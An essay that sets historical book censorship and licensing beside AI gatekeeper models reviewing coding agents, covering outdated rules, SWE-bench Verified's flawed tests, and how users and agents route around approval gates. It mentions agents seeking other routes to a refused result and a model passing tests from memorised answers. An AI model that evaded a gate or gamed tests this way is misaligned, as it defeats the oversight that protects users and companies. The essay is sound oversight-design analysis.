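In March 1616 the Congregation of the Index, the Vatican body that banned books, condemned the view that the earth moves around the sun. According to Palumbo's *…that the Earth moves and the Sun stands still*, the Congregation banned a letter by the friar Paolo Antonio Foscarini and suspended works by Nicolaus Copernicus and Diego de Zúñiga until they were corrected. It later banned books by Johannes Kepler and Galileo, and every other book that taught that the earth moves.

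The theologians consulted about the earth's motion in 1616 answered within five days. They called the idea "absurd and false in philosophy", which then included natural science, and also objected to it on religious grounds. According to *What does the Decree on Copernicanism Say?*, they relied on the accepted science of the day. The Holy Office, also known as the Inquisition, never formally adopted their harsher finding that part of the theory was heretical. The ban therefore rested partly on physics, which changed over the next century.

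The Church's 1758 Index of Forbidden Books dropped the general ban on books teaching that the earth moves, but it still listed the five works by Copernicus, Zúñiga, Foscarini, Kepler and Galileo. A censor could read this as permission to approve new astronomy books or as confirmation that the original condemnation stood.

Giuseppe Settele, a priest and professor at Rome's university, ran into this ambiguity when he wrote up his lectures on optics and astronomy. The astronomy volume treated the earth's motion as a fact (Finocchiaro 2005, *Retrying Galileo, 1633–1992*). On 3 January 1820 Filippo Anfossi, Rome's chief book censor, refused permission to print it. Settele appealed to Pope Pius VII, who passed the case to the Holy Office.

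Anfossi wrote that if the Holy See had judged the theory contrary to Scripture in 1616, "so it is still in 1820." Maurizio Olivieri, a friar at the Holy Office who took Settele's side, answered that the reasons for the old judgment no longer held. In 1616 people thought that a moving earth would disrupt the seas, the rivers and the flight of birds. Astronomers had since removed those difficulties, so the theory Settele taught was not the one the Church had condemned. The argument was clever because it let the Holy Office change the rule without admitting that the original decision was a mistake.

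On 16 August 1820 the cardinals of the Holy Office unanimously sided with Settele, and the pope agreed. The Holy Office's *Decree of Approval for the Work "Elements of Astronomy" by Giuseppe Settele* allowed authors to defend the earth's motion as Catholic astronomers then commonly did. It also asked for a note in the book explaining that the old difficulties no longer applied.

Anfossi gave his approval, withdrew it, and printed a fifteen-page booklet of objections. The booklet carried no licence and no printer's name, although his job was to enforce such requirements. The pope let another official sign, and the book came out on 2 January 1821, almost exactly a year after the refusal.

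The victory applied to only one book. In April 1822 Anfossi refused to let a Roman journal print an extract from it. That September the Holy Office ruled that the chief censor must no longer refuse books for teaching that the earth moves, and Anfossi finally signed. The five old books stayed on the Index. In 1829, according to an account that Finocchiaro quotes, clergy in Warsaw refused to attend a service for a new statue of Copernicus because his book was still banned. A new edition of the Index left out all five books without comment in 1835.

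The wish to avoid blame explains some of this history. Olivieri recalled hearing that earlier chief censors referred difficult cases to the Holy Office, and observed that this spared them personal responsibility. But it does not explain Anfossi's refusal well. The pope had told him through an official that he wanted the book approved, so refusing was the risky choice, and Anfossi said his conscience forbade him to approve it. He seems to have sincerely believed that an old ruling was still binding, whatever had happened since. Protecting him from blame would not have changed his mind, but a clear repeal in 1758 might have.

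### Writing for the censor

Casanovas (1989), in *Giuseppe Settele and the final annulment of the decree of 1616*, argues that Settele would have had no difficulty if he had written "supposing" the earth moves around the sun. Anfossi's objections support this, since he accepted the theory as a hypothesis. A senior Vatican official also urged Settele to present it that way, but Settele refused.

Settele did agree to one change, replacing "The Earth being in motion around the sun" with "Given the earth's motion around the sun", but he told the officials that the substance was unchanged and that the book still demonstrated the motion.

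Most authors have less reason to fight over a phrase. If they all write "hypothesis", their books pass, the censor records no dispute, and the rule appears harmless, but readers learn less than the authors know. An outdated rule can therefore do damage even when the approver refuses nothing, because people have learned to write what will pass.

### When the work changes

The work that a rule covers can also change. Jestina Clayton learned to braid hair as a child in Sierra Leone and wanted to do it for a living in Utah. The state required a cosmetology licence, which took about 2,000 hours of training, much of it in cutting, colouring and chemical treatments that braiders don't use. Legislators had written the rule with ordinary salons in mind. In *Clayton v. Steinagel* (2012), a federal court held that Utah could not apply it to her.

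Other courts have been more deferential. In 2018 a federal appeals court upheld Missouri's requirement that braiders complete 1,500 hours of training, although the state's legislature replaced it with a simple registration soon afterwards. Cosmetologists gain when a licence keeps braiders out, so capture may help such rules survive. But such a rule can also last without anybody defending it, because a legislature has to act to change it.

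### Where an AI gate keeps its rules

Some of a gatekeeper model's standards are in its written instructions, which a developer can edit in an afternoon. The rest are in its weights, the numbers it learned in training, which affect how it interprets those instructions. For example, a rule against running untrusted code is only useful if the model recognises the command that downloads the code. If someone releases a new installation tool after the model's training ends, the model may not recognise that the tool's commands fall under the rule, even if the rule itself is up to date.

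Gatekeeper models have changed quickly so far. Claude Code's classifier moved from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 within months. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, in sessions that Anthropic's server reviews, Sonnet 5 now checks only the calls that the server doesn't cover. Users can choose a different classifier model, and Anthropic's example of the setting selects the older Sonnet 4.6. A company might sensibly keep an older model because it has tested that version. But if it forgets the setting, the old model will go on reviewing whatever newer agents the company adopts.

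It is harder to tell whether the gate in Codex still runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking, as it did at launch. In *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a customer also asked which model the reviewer used and whether that choice was fixed. Customers need to know this because changing the model can change what the gate approves, even if the written rules stay the same.

Customers can freeze written rules as well. Anthropic ships its classifier with fixed instructions that have three editable parts, for what to trust, what to block and what to exempt. OpenAI publishes its reviewer's policy, which companies and users can customise. OpenAI advises them to copy the whole default policy before adapting it, which is a good way to avoid deleting an important rule by accident. But when OpenAI improves the default, their copies keep the old wording unless somebody updates them.

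None of this shows that any deployed gate's standards have already stopped changing. Users' complaints push coding gates towards leniency, so old exemptions are a greater worry there than old prohibitions. Prohibitions are more likely to remain after the reasons for them are gone in gates on dangerous knowledge, because a wrong approval could cause a scandal, while a student whose chemistry question is refused just looks elsewhere instead of complaining.

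### A test that rejected correct answers

The clearest AI example of an outdated standard is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems drawn from real bug reports, which OpenAI released in August 2024. A model receives a bug report and the faulty program, writes a repair, and succeeds if the repair passes tests that the model can't see. The benchmark only scores repairs, but developers could use the same kind of tests as a gate to block repairs that fail.

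OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82, or 59.4 percent. In 49 cases the tests required the repair to be written in a particular way. For example, one set of tests required a function named "get_annotation", a name that was not in the bug report, so a correct repair that used any other name could fail. In another 26 cases the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

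The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4 percent of the full benchmark. They mattered less when models were weaker, because most failures were then the model's own fault. Suppose, for illustration, that the flawed tests reject every correct repair, and that a model is equally good at flawed and sound problems:

| Problems the model can really solve | Its score | Failures that are the tests' fault |
|---|---|---|
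| 40% | 33% | 10% |
| 70% | 59% | 28% |
| 95% | 79% | 76% |

The tests are the same in every row, but three-quarters of the strongest model's failures are test errors. A gate that kept the same rules while the agents it reviewed became safer would have a similar problem, because a growing share of its refusals would be wrong.

Models could still pass some of the flawed tests if they had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One problem's tests required a setting called "edit_only", and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the program's release notes. The benchmark rewarded knowing what the examiner expected, much as Anfossi's rule rewarded authors who knew to write "hypothesis".

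OpenAI had an interest in the outcome. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that leaked answers can make rival models look better. But the flaws in OpenAI's examples are visible in the problems themselves, and *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, also labels the benchmark as flawed. Three experts had reviewed every problem before the benchmark's release, so even a carefully drafted standard evidently needs to be checked again later.

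### Can a newer model keep the standard current?

Keeping a standard current means judging work that the old rules didn't cover. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could do this for proposals in AI safety research. Ten researchers scored model-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. From the judgments these researchers felt most confident about, the paper selected 92 pairs in which one proposal was clearly better.

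The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the researchers' choice 60 percent of the time, while Baig and colleagues estimated that other experts would do so 77 percent of the time. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40 and 60 percent, so even the best result was barely distinguishable from chance. Every other model tested, including the newer Claude Opus 5, scored within that range.

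Each proposal answered a question about AI safety, and the models gave too much weight to how well it did so, even though the guidelines told reviewers not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on pairs of proposals that answered the same one, though there were only 18 such pairs. A gatekeeper with this bias could reject a valuable idea because it didn't fit the original question.

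The human judgments used as the standard were also inconsistent. Researchers agreed with one another's preferences only 53 percent of the time before discussion, and agreement on the confident judgments made after discussion was still only 68 percent before further filtering. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post about *TASTE* objected that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the models had also worked with too little effort, so the test may understate what both could do.

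Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognising dangerous commands, so upgrading a coding gate's model may well help. But judging research is much harder, and TASTE is a good reason to test each new version on the kind of work it has to approve, rather than assume that it will have better judgement about everything.

### A standard that should stay fixed

The proof checker Lean, by contrast, applies logical rules that don't depend on the state of scientific knowledge, the methods of a profession or the ability of current models. A valid proof from 2026 will still be valid in 2126, even if mathematicians find it clumsy by then.

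Developers may still have to fix a bug in Lean or make it faster, but they shouldn't relax its rules just because AI systems have become better at mathematics. Keeping the rules stable lets anyone rerun an old proof and expect the same result.

The rule "Never delete the only copy of a file without permission" may be worth keeping for decades, but a list of commands that delete files will need regular additions. Developers can therefore keep a rule's purpose fixed while they update the facts needed to apply it.

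### Changing a rule without weakening it

One objection to updating a gate's rules is that making them easy to change also makes them easy to weaken. Anyone who wants the gate relaxed can call its rules outdated, and a company that gains from a less strict gate has a reason to agree. This objection is strongest for actions that nobody can undo, but it justifies controlling how rules change rather than leaving them alone for two centuries.

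Expiry dates force someone to reconsider a rule. The Commons could end press licensing in 1695 by refusing to renew the Act, whereas the decree of 1616 had no end date, so changing it required someone to reopen the question. A gate's prohibitions should stay in force past their expiry dates until someone has reviewed them, because otherwise a busy developer could remove an important protection by forgetting to renew it. Exemptions are better suited to lapsing automatically. If a company forgets to renew a trusted domain, the gate reviews some extra uploads, which is annoying but safe.

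An appeal works best if it goes to a different body. Settele's succeeded because the Holy Office could overrule Anfossi, who had refused his work. In Codex, when a user approves an action that was refused, it goes back to the same reviewer under the same policy. That can correct a mistake about what the user wanted, but it is unlikely to reveal that the policy is out of date. Whoever hears the appeal should also be able to change the rule, since Anfossi refused Settele's work again after being overruled. Appeals also have to be open to everyone, because Settele's took a year even with two allies inside the Holy Office.

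When a gatekeeper refuses a command, developers normally can't see what the command would have done. They can find out by **rerunning refused commands** in an isolated copy of the system, where any damage is harmless. Codex makes this easier by keeping records of review sessions by default, and OpenAI suggests analysing past traffic before changing the policy.

How many refusals would a developer need to rerun? If a share *q* of the actions that a rule blocks are harmful, the probability of finding no harmful ones in a random sample of *n* is

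(1 − *q*)^*n*

With *q* at 5 percent and *n* at 60, this is about 4.6 percent. Sixty harmless results are therefore fairly good evidence that fewer than one in 20 of the blocked actions are harmful. For similar evidence that fewer than one in 100 are, the developer needs about 300 harmless results. That may be enough to drop a rule about scratch files, but not one about production databases, where one harmful action in 200 could outweigh all the time saved. An isolated copy also can't show every kind of harm, such as what a stranger would do with a leaked password.

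Re-testing is the most promising of these remedies for coding agents, because it takes little effort and bases the case for change on results instead of complaints. It works better if developers record why they made each rule. Olivieri could argue that the ban of 1616 had lost its basis because the decree had called the earth's motion false as well as contrary to Scripture. A rule that reads "block deletions here, because there is no backup" gives a later reviewer a similar factual claim to check. Anyone who wants the rule lifted has to show that a working backup now exists.

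## Routing around the gate

Even an honest, fast and up-to-date gatekeeper fails if people or models can get the result they want without its approval.

Suppose a gatekeeper model refuses to let a coding agent delete old branches on a shared server. The user could switch the gate off and tell the agent to try again. The user's company could write a standing permission that covers the command, or move its staff to a product without a gate. The agent itself could look for another way to get the same result. Distinguishing these three actors is useful because users and companies respond to expense, inconvenience and penalties, while an agent responds to its training and to the limits the software enforces.

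Users can sometimes legitimately run a command by hand, such as when Claude Code's gate would refuse it whatever they said. But if their company requires a review of every deletion on its servers, a user who deletes something by hand has routed around the gate.

### When avoiding a gate pays

A person has a reason to avoid a gate when

*D* + *rV* > *cP*

where *D* is the cost of the delay, *r* the chance of a refusal, *V* the value lost if the gate refuses, *c* the chance of being caught and *P* the penalty.

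In an invented example from the London book trade, a printer expects to earn £20 from a pamphlet. Waiting for a licence would cost £1 in lost sales, and the licenser refuses one pamphlet in four, so applying has an expected cost of £1 + 0.25 × £20, or £6. Printing in secret carries a one in ten chance of a £40 fine, an expected cost of £4, so the printer does better without a licence. Applying would be better if the fine rose above £60, the authorities caught more than 15 percent of offenders, or the licenser refused fewer than 15 percent of pamphlets.

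Now suppose the printer knows that the licenser will refuse. Applying then costs £21, and only a fine above £210 would deter secret printing. People with the most objectionable work therefore have the strongest reason to avoid the gate, so the cases an approver receives may look much safer than the full set.

Most users of coding agents aren't fined for skipping a check, so for them *c* is the chance that an unreviewed action goes wrong and *P* is the damage it would do. If some of that damage would fall on colleagues, a user who counts only their own share will skip the check too readily.

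### Secret presses in England

In its order of June 1643, which Milton attacked in *Areopagitica*, Parliament admitted that earlier orders had little or no effect. People had set up private presses "in corners", and printed so much that "no industry could be sufficient" to find and punish them all. Some had also pirated the Stationers' Company's most profitable books in revenge against members who informed on them. Parliament responded by authorising searches and letting officers break open doors. Milton predicted that the new order would do nothing to suppress the scandalous and seditious books it mainly targeted.

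Banning a book could also make it more valuable. Robertson (2009), in *Censorship and Conflict in Seventeenth-Century England*, describes a Kent gentleman who could have bought Sir Edward Dering's speeches for 14 pence one evening in 1642. After the Commons ordered the book burnt, a crown (60 pence) was not enough to buy it. In 1668 the diarist Samuel Pepys paid 24 shillings for a second-hand copy of Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, which had once cost eight, because the bishops would not allow a reprint. Booksellers paid printers more for unlicensed work than for licensed work. In the inequality, a ban raised both *V* and *P*.

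Some of the enforcers joined in the illegal printing. Agents of Samuel Mearne, a warden of the Stationers' Company, seized 1,500 copies of a religious treatise from the bookseller Francis Smith. Mearne gave most of them to the Bishop of London but apparently kept some back, and two of his favourites soon reprinted the book. They put Smith's name on it so he would take the blame if the authorities found it.

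Robertson quotes another scholar's judgement that the amount of unlicensed printing is "impossible to compute". Many licensed books carried no printed licence, and many never appeared in the Company's register. In 1676, at least 148 unregistered books bore genuine licences. A book missing from the register might therefore have been illegal, or its publisher might have skipped registration to save the fourpenny fee.

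The government made this worse by seldom pursuing a book merely because it lacked a licence. While the Act of 1662 was in force, the government seems to have brought charges only over works that it also considered seditious. This was efficient, as Robertson argues, because messengers didn't waste time on harmless books. But it also meant that the printer of a harmless book could skip the licence at almost no risk, and that officials could learn little from a missing licence.

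Many works evaded English licensing, but the system still deterred people. Roger L'Estrange, the Surveyor of the Press, reported in July 1664 that he and his deputies had recently seized more than 31,000 pamphlets. In the mid-1660s the presses produced fewer works than at any other time between 1649 and 1684. After licensing ended, average output rose 23 percent, from 1,536 titles a year in 1691–94 to 1,896 in 1695–1700. The rise can't be attributed to the end of approval alone, because the Act had also limited the number of printers and presses. But it fits Robertson's view that fear of the censor kept many works from being written or printed.

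### Malesherbes and the tacit permission

Presses just across the border printed in French, which made it easier for eighteenth-century French authors to avoid the royal censors. *La Censure Royale à la fin du dix-huitième siècle* (Cerf, 1967) describes two streams of books, one that passed through the censors and one that avoided them. Censors who were too strict risked receiving fewer books and driving more into the illegal trade.

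Strict censorship could also make books bolder. In a 1773 letter, the mathematician Jean d'Alembert described authors who would have toned down their work by half for the sake of peace. When they saw that the censors wanted to cut everything, they cut nothing and sent the manuscript to a publisher such as Marc Michel Rey in Amsterdam. A more lenient censor would have got half of what he wanted from these authors.

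Guillaume-Chrétien de Lamoignon de Malesherbes ran the royal book-trade office from about 1750 to 1763. He greatly expanded the use of "tacit permissions", which had existed since the 1710s. Rideau (2008), in *Commentary on Diderot's Letter on the book trade (1763)*, explains that they covered works the Crown would not openly endorse. A French printer could produce such a book with a title page that made it look foreign. Readers could get the forbidden books from abroad anyway, so the choice was largely whether French or foreign firms would earn the money. Malesherbes also believed that the truth would come out only if people could write.

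By the later eighteenth century, according to Cerf, censors could choose among three kinds of permission:

| Permission | Official record | What the public saw |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Sealed and registered | The censor's name and approval, printed in the book |
| Tacit permission | Registered but not sealed | No censor's name |
| Simple tolerance | None in the official registers | Nothing, because the police pretended not to know |

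The lower grades protected censors as well as the book trade. In 1758 a censor named Tercier approved *De l'esprit*, by the philosopher Claude-Adrien Helvétius, for a full privilege. The royal council stopped its sale within two weeks, and Tercier lost both his post as censor and his job in the foreign ministry. A censor who had watched this would hesitate to put his name to a daring book, but might approve it anonymously.

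Over time the tacit permissions became so official that censors grew nervous about them too, and began granting simple tolerance instead. A bookseller with a simple tolerance had to be ready to make the whole edition disappear when the police warned him. Malesherbes noted that some booksellers got into trouble because they relied on a tolerance they had only assumed they had.

The policy did not keep all of the trade at home, and the illegal trade survived Malesherbes. The Société typographique de Neuchâtel, a Swiss publisher founded in 1769, smuggled forbidden and pirated books into France for the next twenty years, according to History Today's *‘A Literary Tour de France’ by Robert Darnton review*. Licensed printers also took part in the illegal trade, and McLeod's *Licensing Loyalty* lists some of them by town. In about 1763, the philosopher Denis Diderot challenged the authorities to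 name one banned work that hadn't become as common as a permitted one within four months, but he was writing as an advocate, at the request of a Paris bookseller whose trade stood to gain from looser rules.

Censorship explains only some of this smuggling. The Neuchâtel firm published about 220 works, and History of Information's *The French Book Trade in Enlightenment Europe Project* reports that most were counterfeit or pirated editions. Paris firms tightly controlled French publishing, so readers also had reason to buy pirated copies of acceptable books. In 1777 the government responded with another new permit, the *permission simple*. *The French booktrade and the ‘permission simple’ of 1777* explains that the government wanted to avoid giving up control over a vast category of books.

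Historians disagree about how badly the censors had failed. Burrows and Curran, in *How Swiss was the Société Typographique de Neuchâtel?*, question whether the firm, whose rich archive has shaped the modern picture of the book trade, was typical. Seaward (2013) argues that French censorship of foreign presses between 1770 and 1789 was highly focused and could be remarkably successful. A large illegal trade could still have existed, since a government that gives up on most forbidden books can concentrate on the few it fears most.

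When many people avoid a gate, its operators lose control of the work they were meant to review and no longer know what it contains. According to the University of Utah library, Malesherbes, France's chief censor, said that anyone who read only legally published books was a century behind the times. Tacit permissions restored some of that knowledge. An author who applied for one had to show a censor the manuscript, the censor could ask for changes, and the office kept a record. But to get this, the Crown had to let through books it would rather have stopped.

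### When licensed help is scarce

People also go without a licensed professional when they can't find or afford one. If the nearest licensed midwife is a day's journey away, a woman in labour may call an unlicensed neighbour no matter how heavy the penalty, because the delay alone outweighs everything else in the inequality. Kleiner and Soltas found that licensing reduces the number of people in an occupation, so it can add to the scarcity.

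A licensing board can't easily measure this, because its records list only licence holders. But the study of midwife laws by Anderson and colleagues counted deaths among all mothers, not just those attended by licensed midwives, so the estimated fall in deaths already accounts for any women whom the laws pushed towards unlicensed help. The benefit of those laws therefore seems to have outweighed the harm from avoidance.

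### Users who switch the checks off

Under Claude Code's old default the user was the approver, so the easiest way to avoid the gate was to stop approving. Anthropic counted how many people had done so by June 2026:

- 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a standing permission for shell commands.
- 62 percent had at some time bypassed prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.
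- 25 percent of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

The alarming 62 percent figure is the least meaningful, because it counts even users who once told the tool to stop asking about a harmless command. The standing permissions are more worrying because so many were broad. Anthropic reports that 5 percent allowed any shell command and another 43 percent allowed every command for a general-purpose programming language, which gives an agent much the same freedom. If those are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one; if they are shares of the rule-writers, about half did. The sessions with checks off matter most, because no person or model had to approve the agent's actions.

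OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated users switched to Full Access. In this mode, the software enforces no limits on Codex, although OpenAI still trains the model to obey its policy. Other users wrote overly broad permissions or approved commands they didn't fully understand.

Two surveys from the second half of 2026 suggest that many developers still treat approval as a formality. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September and found that 64 percent often approved at least one type of action without looking at it closely. The figure was 61 percent among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67 percent among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

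Developers who knew about the danger weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70 percent often approved without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who hadn't. Wu and colleagues suspected that heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more carelessly, but the gap remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't show that knowledge makes people careless, but it suggests that more warnings would achieve little.

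Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About a fifth approved requests by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee, who sometimes went straight to bypassing permissions, complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 22.4 percent refused to give blanket permission and preferred to decide each time, and 56.1 percent said they would never grant an agent full administrative access. Many people therefore stop checking routine requests carefully but still guard the actions they fear.

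Both surveys relied on volunteers describing their own habits, and neither measured how often people switch the checks off. No figures comparable to Anthropic's June counts seem to have appeared since auto mode became the default in August.

### Making the gate cheaper to use

Anthropic and OpenAI both responded by reducing what users gain from bypassing approval. A gatekeeper model answers in seconds and rarely refuses, so a user gains much less by avoiding it than by avoiding constant prompts.

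Vorwerck reports that Kai Zhou of Nuro built his own gate before auto mode existed. Nuro's engineers hated permission prompts, but the company considered it too dangerous to skip them all. Zhou's gate sent each pending action to a small model, which approved the routine 90 percent and passed anything sensitive to a person. He shelved it when auto mode came out. Anthropic says that Gusto adopted auto mode because fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing checks entirely.

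By the end of April, Auto-review accounted for most of OpenAI staff's usage of the Codex desktop app. This is encouraging, but some of those users may have switched from manual approval rather than from Full Access, in which case they hadn't been avoiding review.

Auto mode also ignores the broadest standing permissions, and some evidence supports distrusting rules that users write. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Policies the users wrote themselves blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decision to a model. However, Anthropic leaves these broad permissions in the user's settings, and they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

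### Models without a gate

A user can also switch to a different model. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them and decide whether to include a gate. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) estimated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model on December 3 was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

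Routing around the gate matters most for gates on text. If a closed chatbot refuses to help someone with a dangerous subject, that person can wait a few months and try a downloadable model of roughly equal general ability. The closed model's gate then delays them, and the length of the delay depends on whether the two models are as close on that subject as they are on benchmarks. Such a gate fails Kraakman's condition that wrongdoers should have no easy substitute. The delay may still be valuable if others use it to prepare defences.

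Users switching to another model is less of a threat with coding agents. A developer who dislikes the gate in Claude Code can already turn it off, and so has little reason to change models to avoid it. A company that switches to a downloadable model can still have review, because OpenAI has published the code for Auto-review and Nuro's prototype shows that a customer can build a simple gate of its own. But the company would have to choose to add a gate, whereas Claude Code's subscribers now get one by default.

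### Penalties, cheaper gates and locked doors

The most direct remedy is a heavier penalty, and seventeenth-century England tried severe ones. In 1684 the courts convicted Thomas Delaune of writing and publishing a defence of religious dissenters, and he, his wife and their two children died in prison within fifteen months. Such punishments surely frightened other authors, but secret printing continued, partly because a banned book sold for more.

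According to *Press Censorship in England* (Callaghan, 2022), John Locke argued that the press needed no prior control as long as every work carried the name of a responsible printer or publisher, whom the courts could punish if it broke the law. Without prior control, publishers face no delay or risk of refusal, so they lose most of their reason to hide. This approach suits books better than deletions on a production server, which a court cannot undo.

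An employer can discipline staff for skipping a required check only if it notices. Only 20 percent of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited what their agents did. Where nobody keeps records, the chance of being caught is close to zero, so a harsher penalty adds little deterrence. Companies that want to deter evasion should start by keeping records.

Supporters of a cheaper gate can point to simple arithmetic. The share of dangerous actions that a gate stops is

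share of actions it reviews × (1 − false-approval rate)

Suppose a gate misses 17 percent of the dangerous actions it reviews, but a quarter of all dangerous actions occur in sessions with the checks off. The gate then stops 0.75 × 0.83, or about 62 percent, of all dangerous actions. A laxer gate that everybody used would stop more if it missed fewer than about 38 percent. This comparison exaggerates the problem if people mostly switch off checks in isolated test environments, where an accident does little harm. It also gives a company with a commercial interest in leniency a respectable argument for it, so the company should have to show that a laxer gate leads people to turn the checks back on.

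A quick gate won't persuade people to use it if they expect a refusal, because they would still lose the full value of the action. Speed doesn't keep the overseen model from bypassing the gate either, because an agent trained to finish tasks may treat a refusal as one more obstacle. This is why Codex stops an agent after repeated refusals and Claude Code hands approval back to the user.

The third remedy is to put the control where the effect occurs. The server that stores the shared branches can refuse to let any account delete them without the right to do so. This protection works even if the user switched the gate off, the company wrote a careless permission or the agent tried something else. Salerno and colleagues note that GitHub's coding agent already works under such a limit, since it can add changes to its own branch but can't push them directly to the project's main branch. Gusto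 gives its agents narrow permissions and sends their requests to outside tools through a controlled checkpoint before auto mode makes any judgement.

English governments had the same idea when they limited the number of presses. L'Estrange even proposed that no printing house should have a back door. The governments had trouble enforcing the limit because a press was small enough to hide, whereas a company's production database is in a known place and under the company's control.

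Withholding permissions from an agent is a crude control. If the agent's job includes deleting branches, some other reviewer still has to judge each request. Permissions also do little against dangerous knowledge, because a reader can use it anywhere. The nearest equivalent there is control over the sale of the materials. For irreversible damage, however, restricting permissions is the best first choice, with a gate that is cheap to run judging the actions that remain allowed. A company that doesn't give its agent permission to delete the production database is protected from that deletion even when somebody has turned the gate off.
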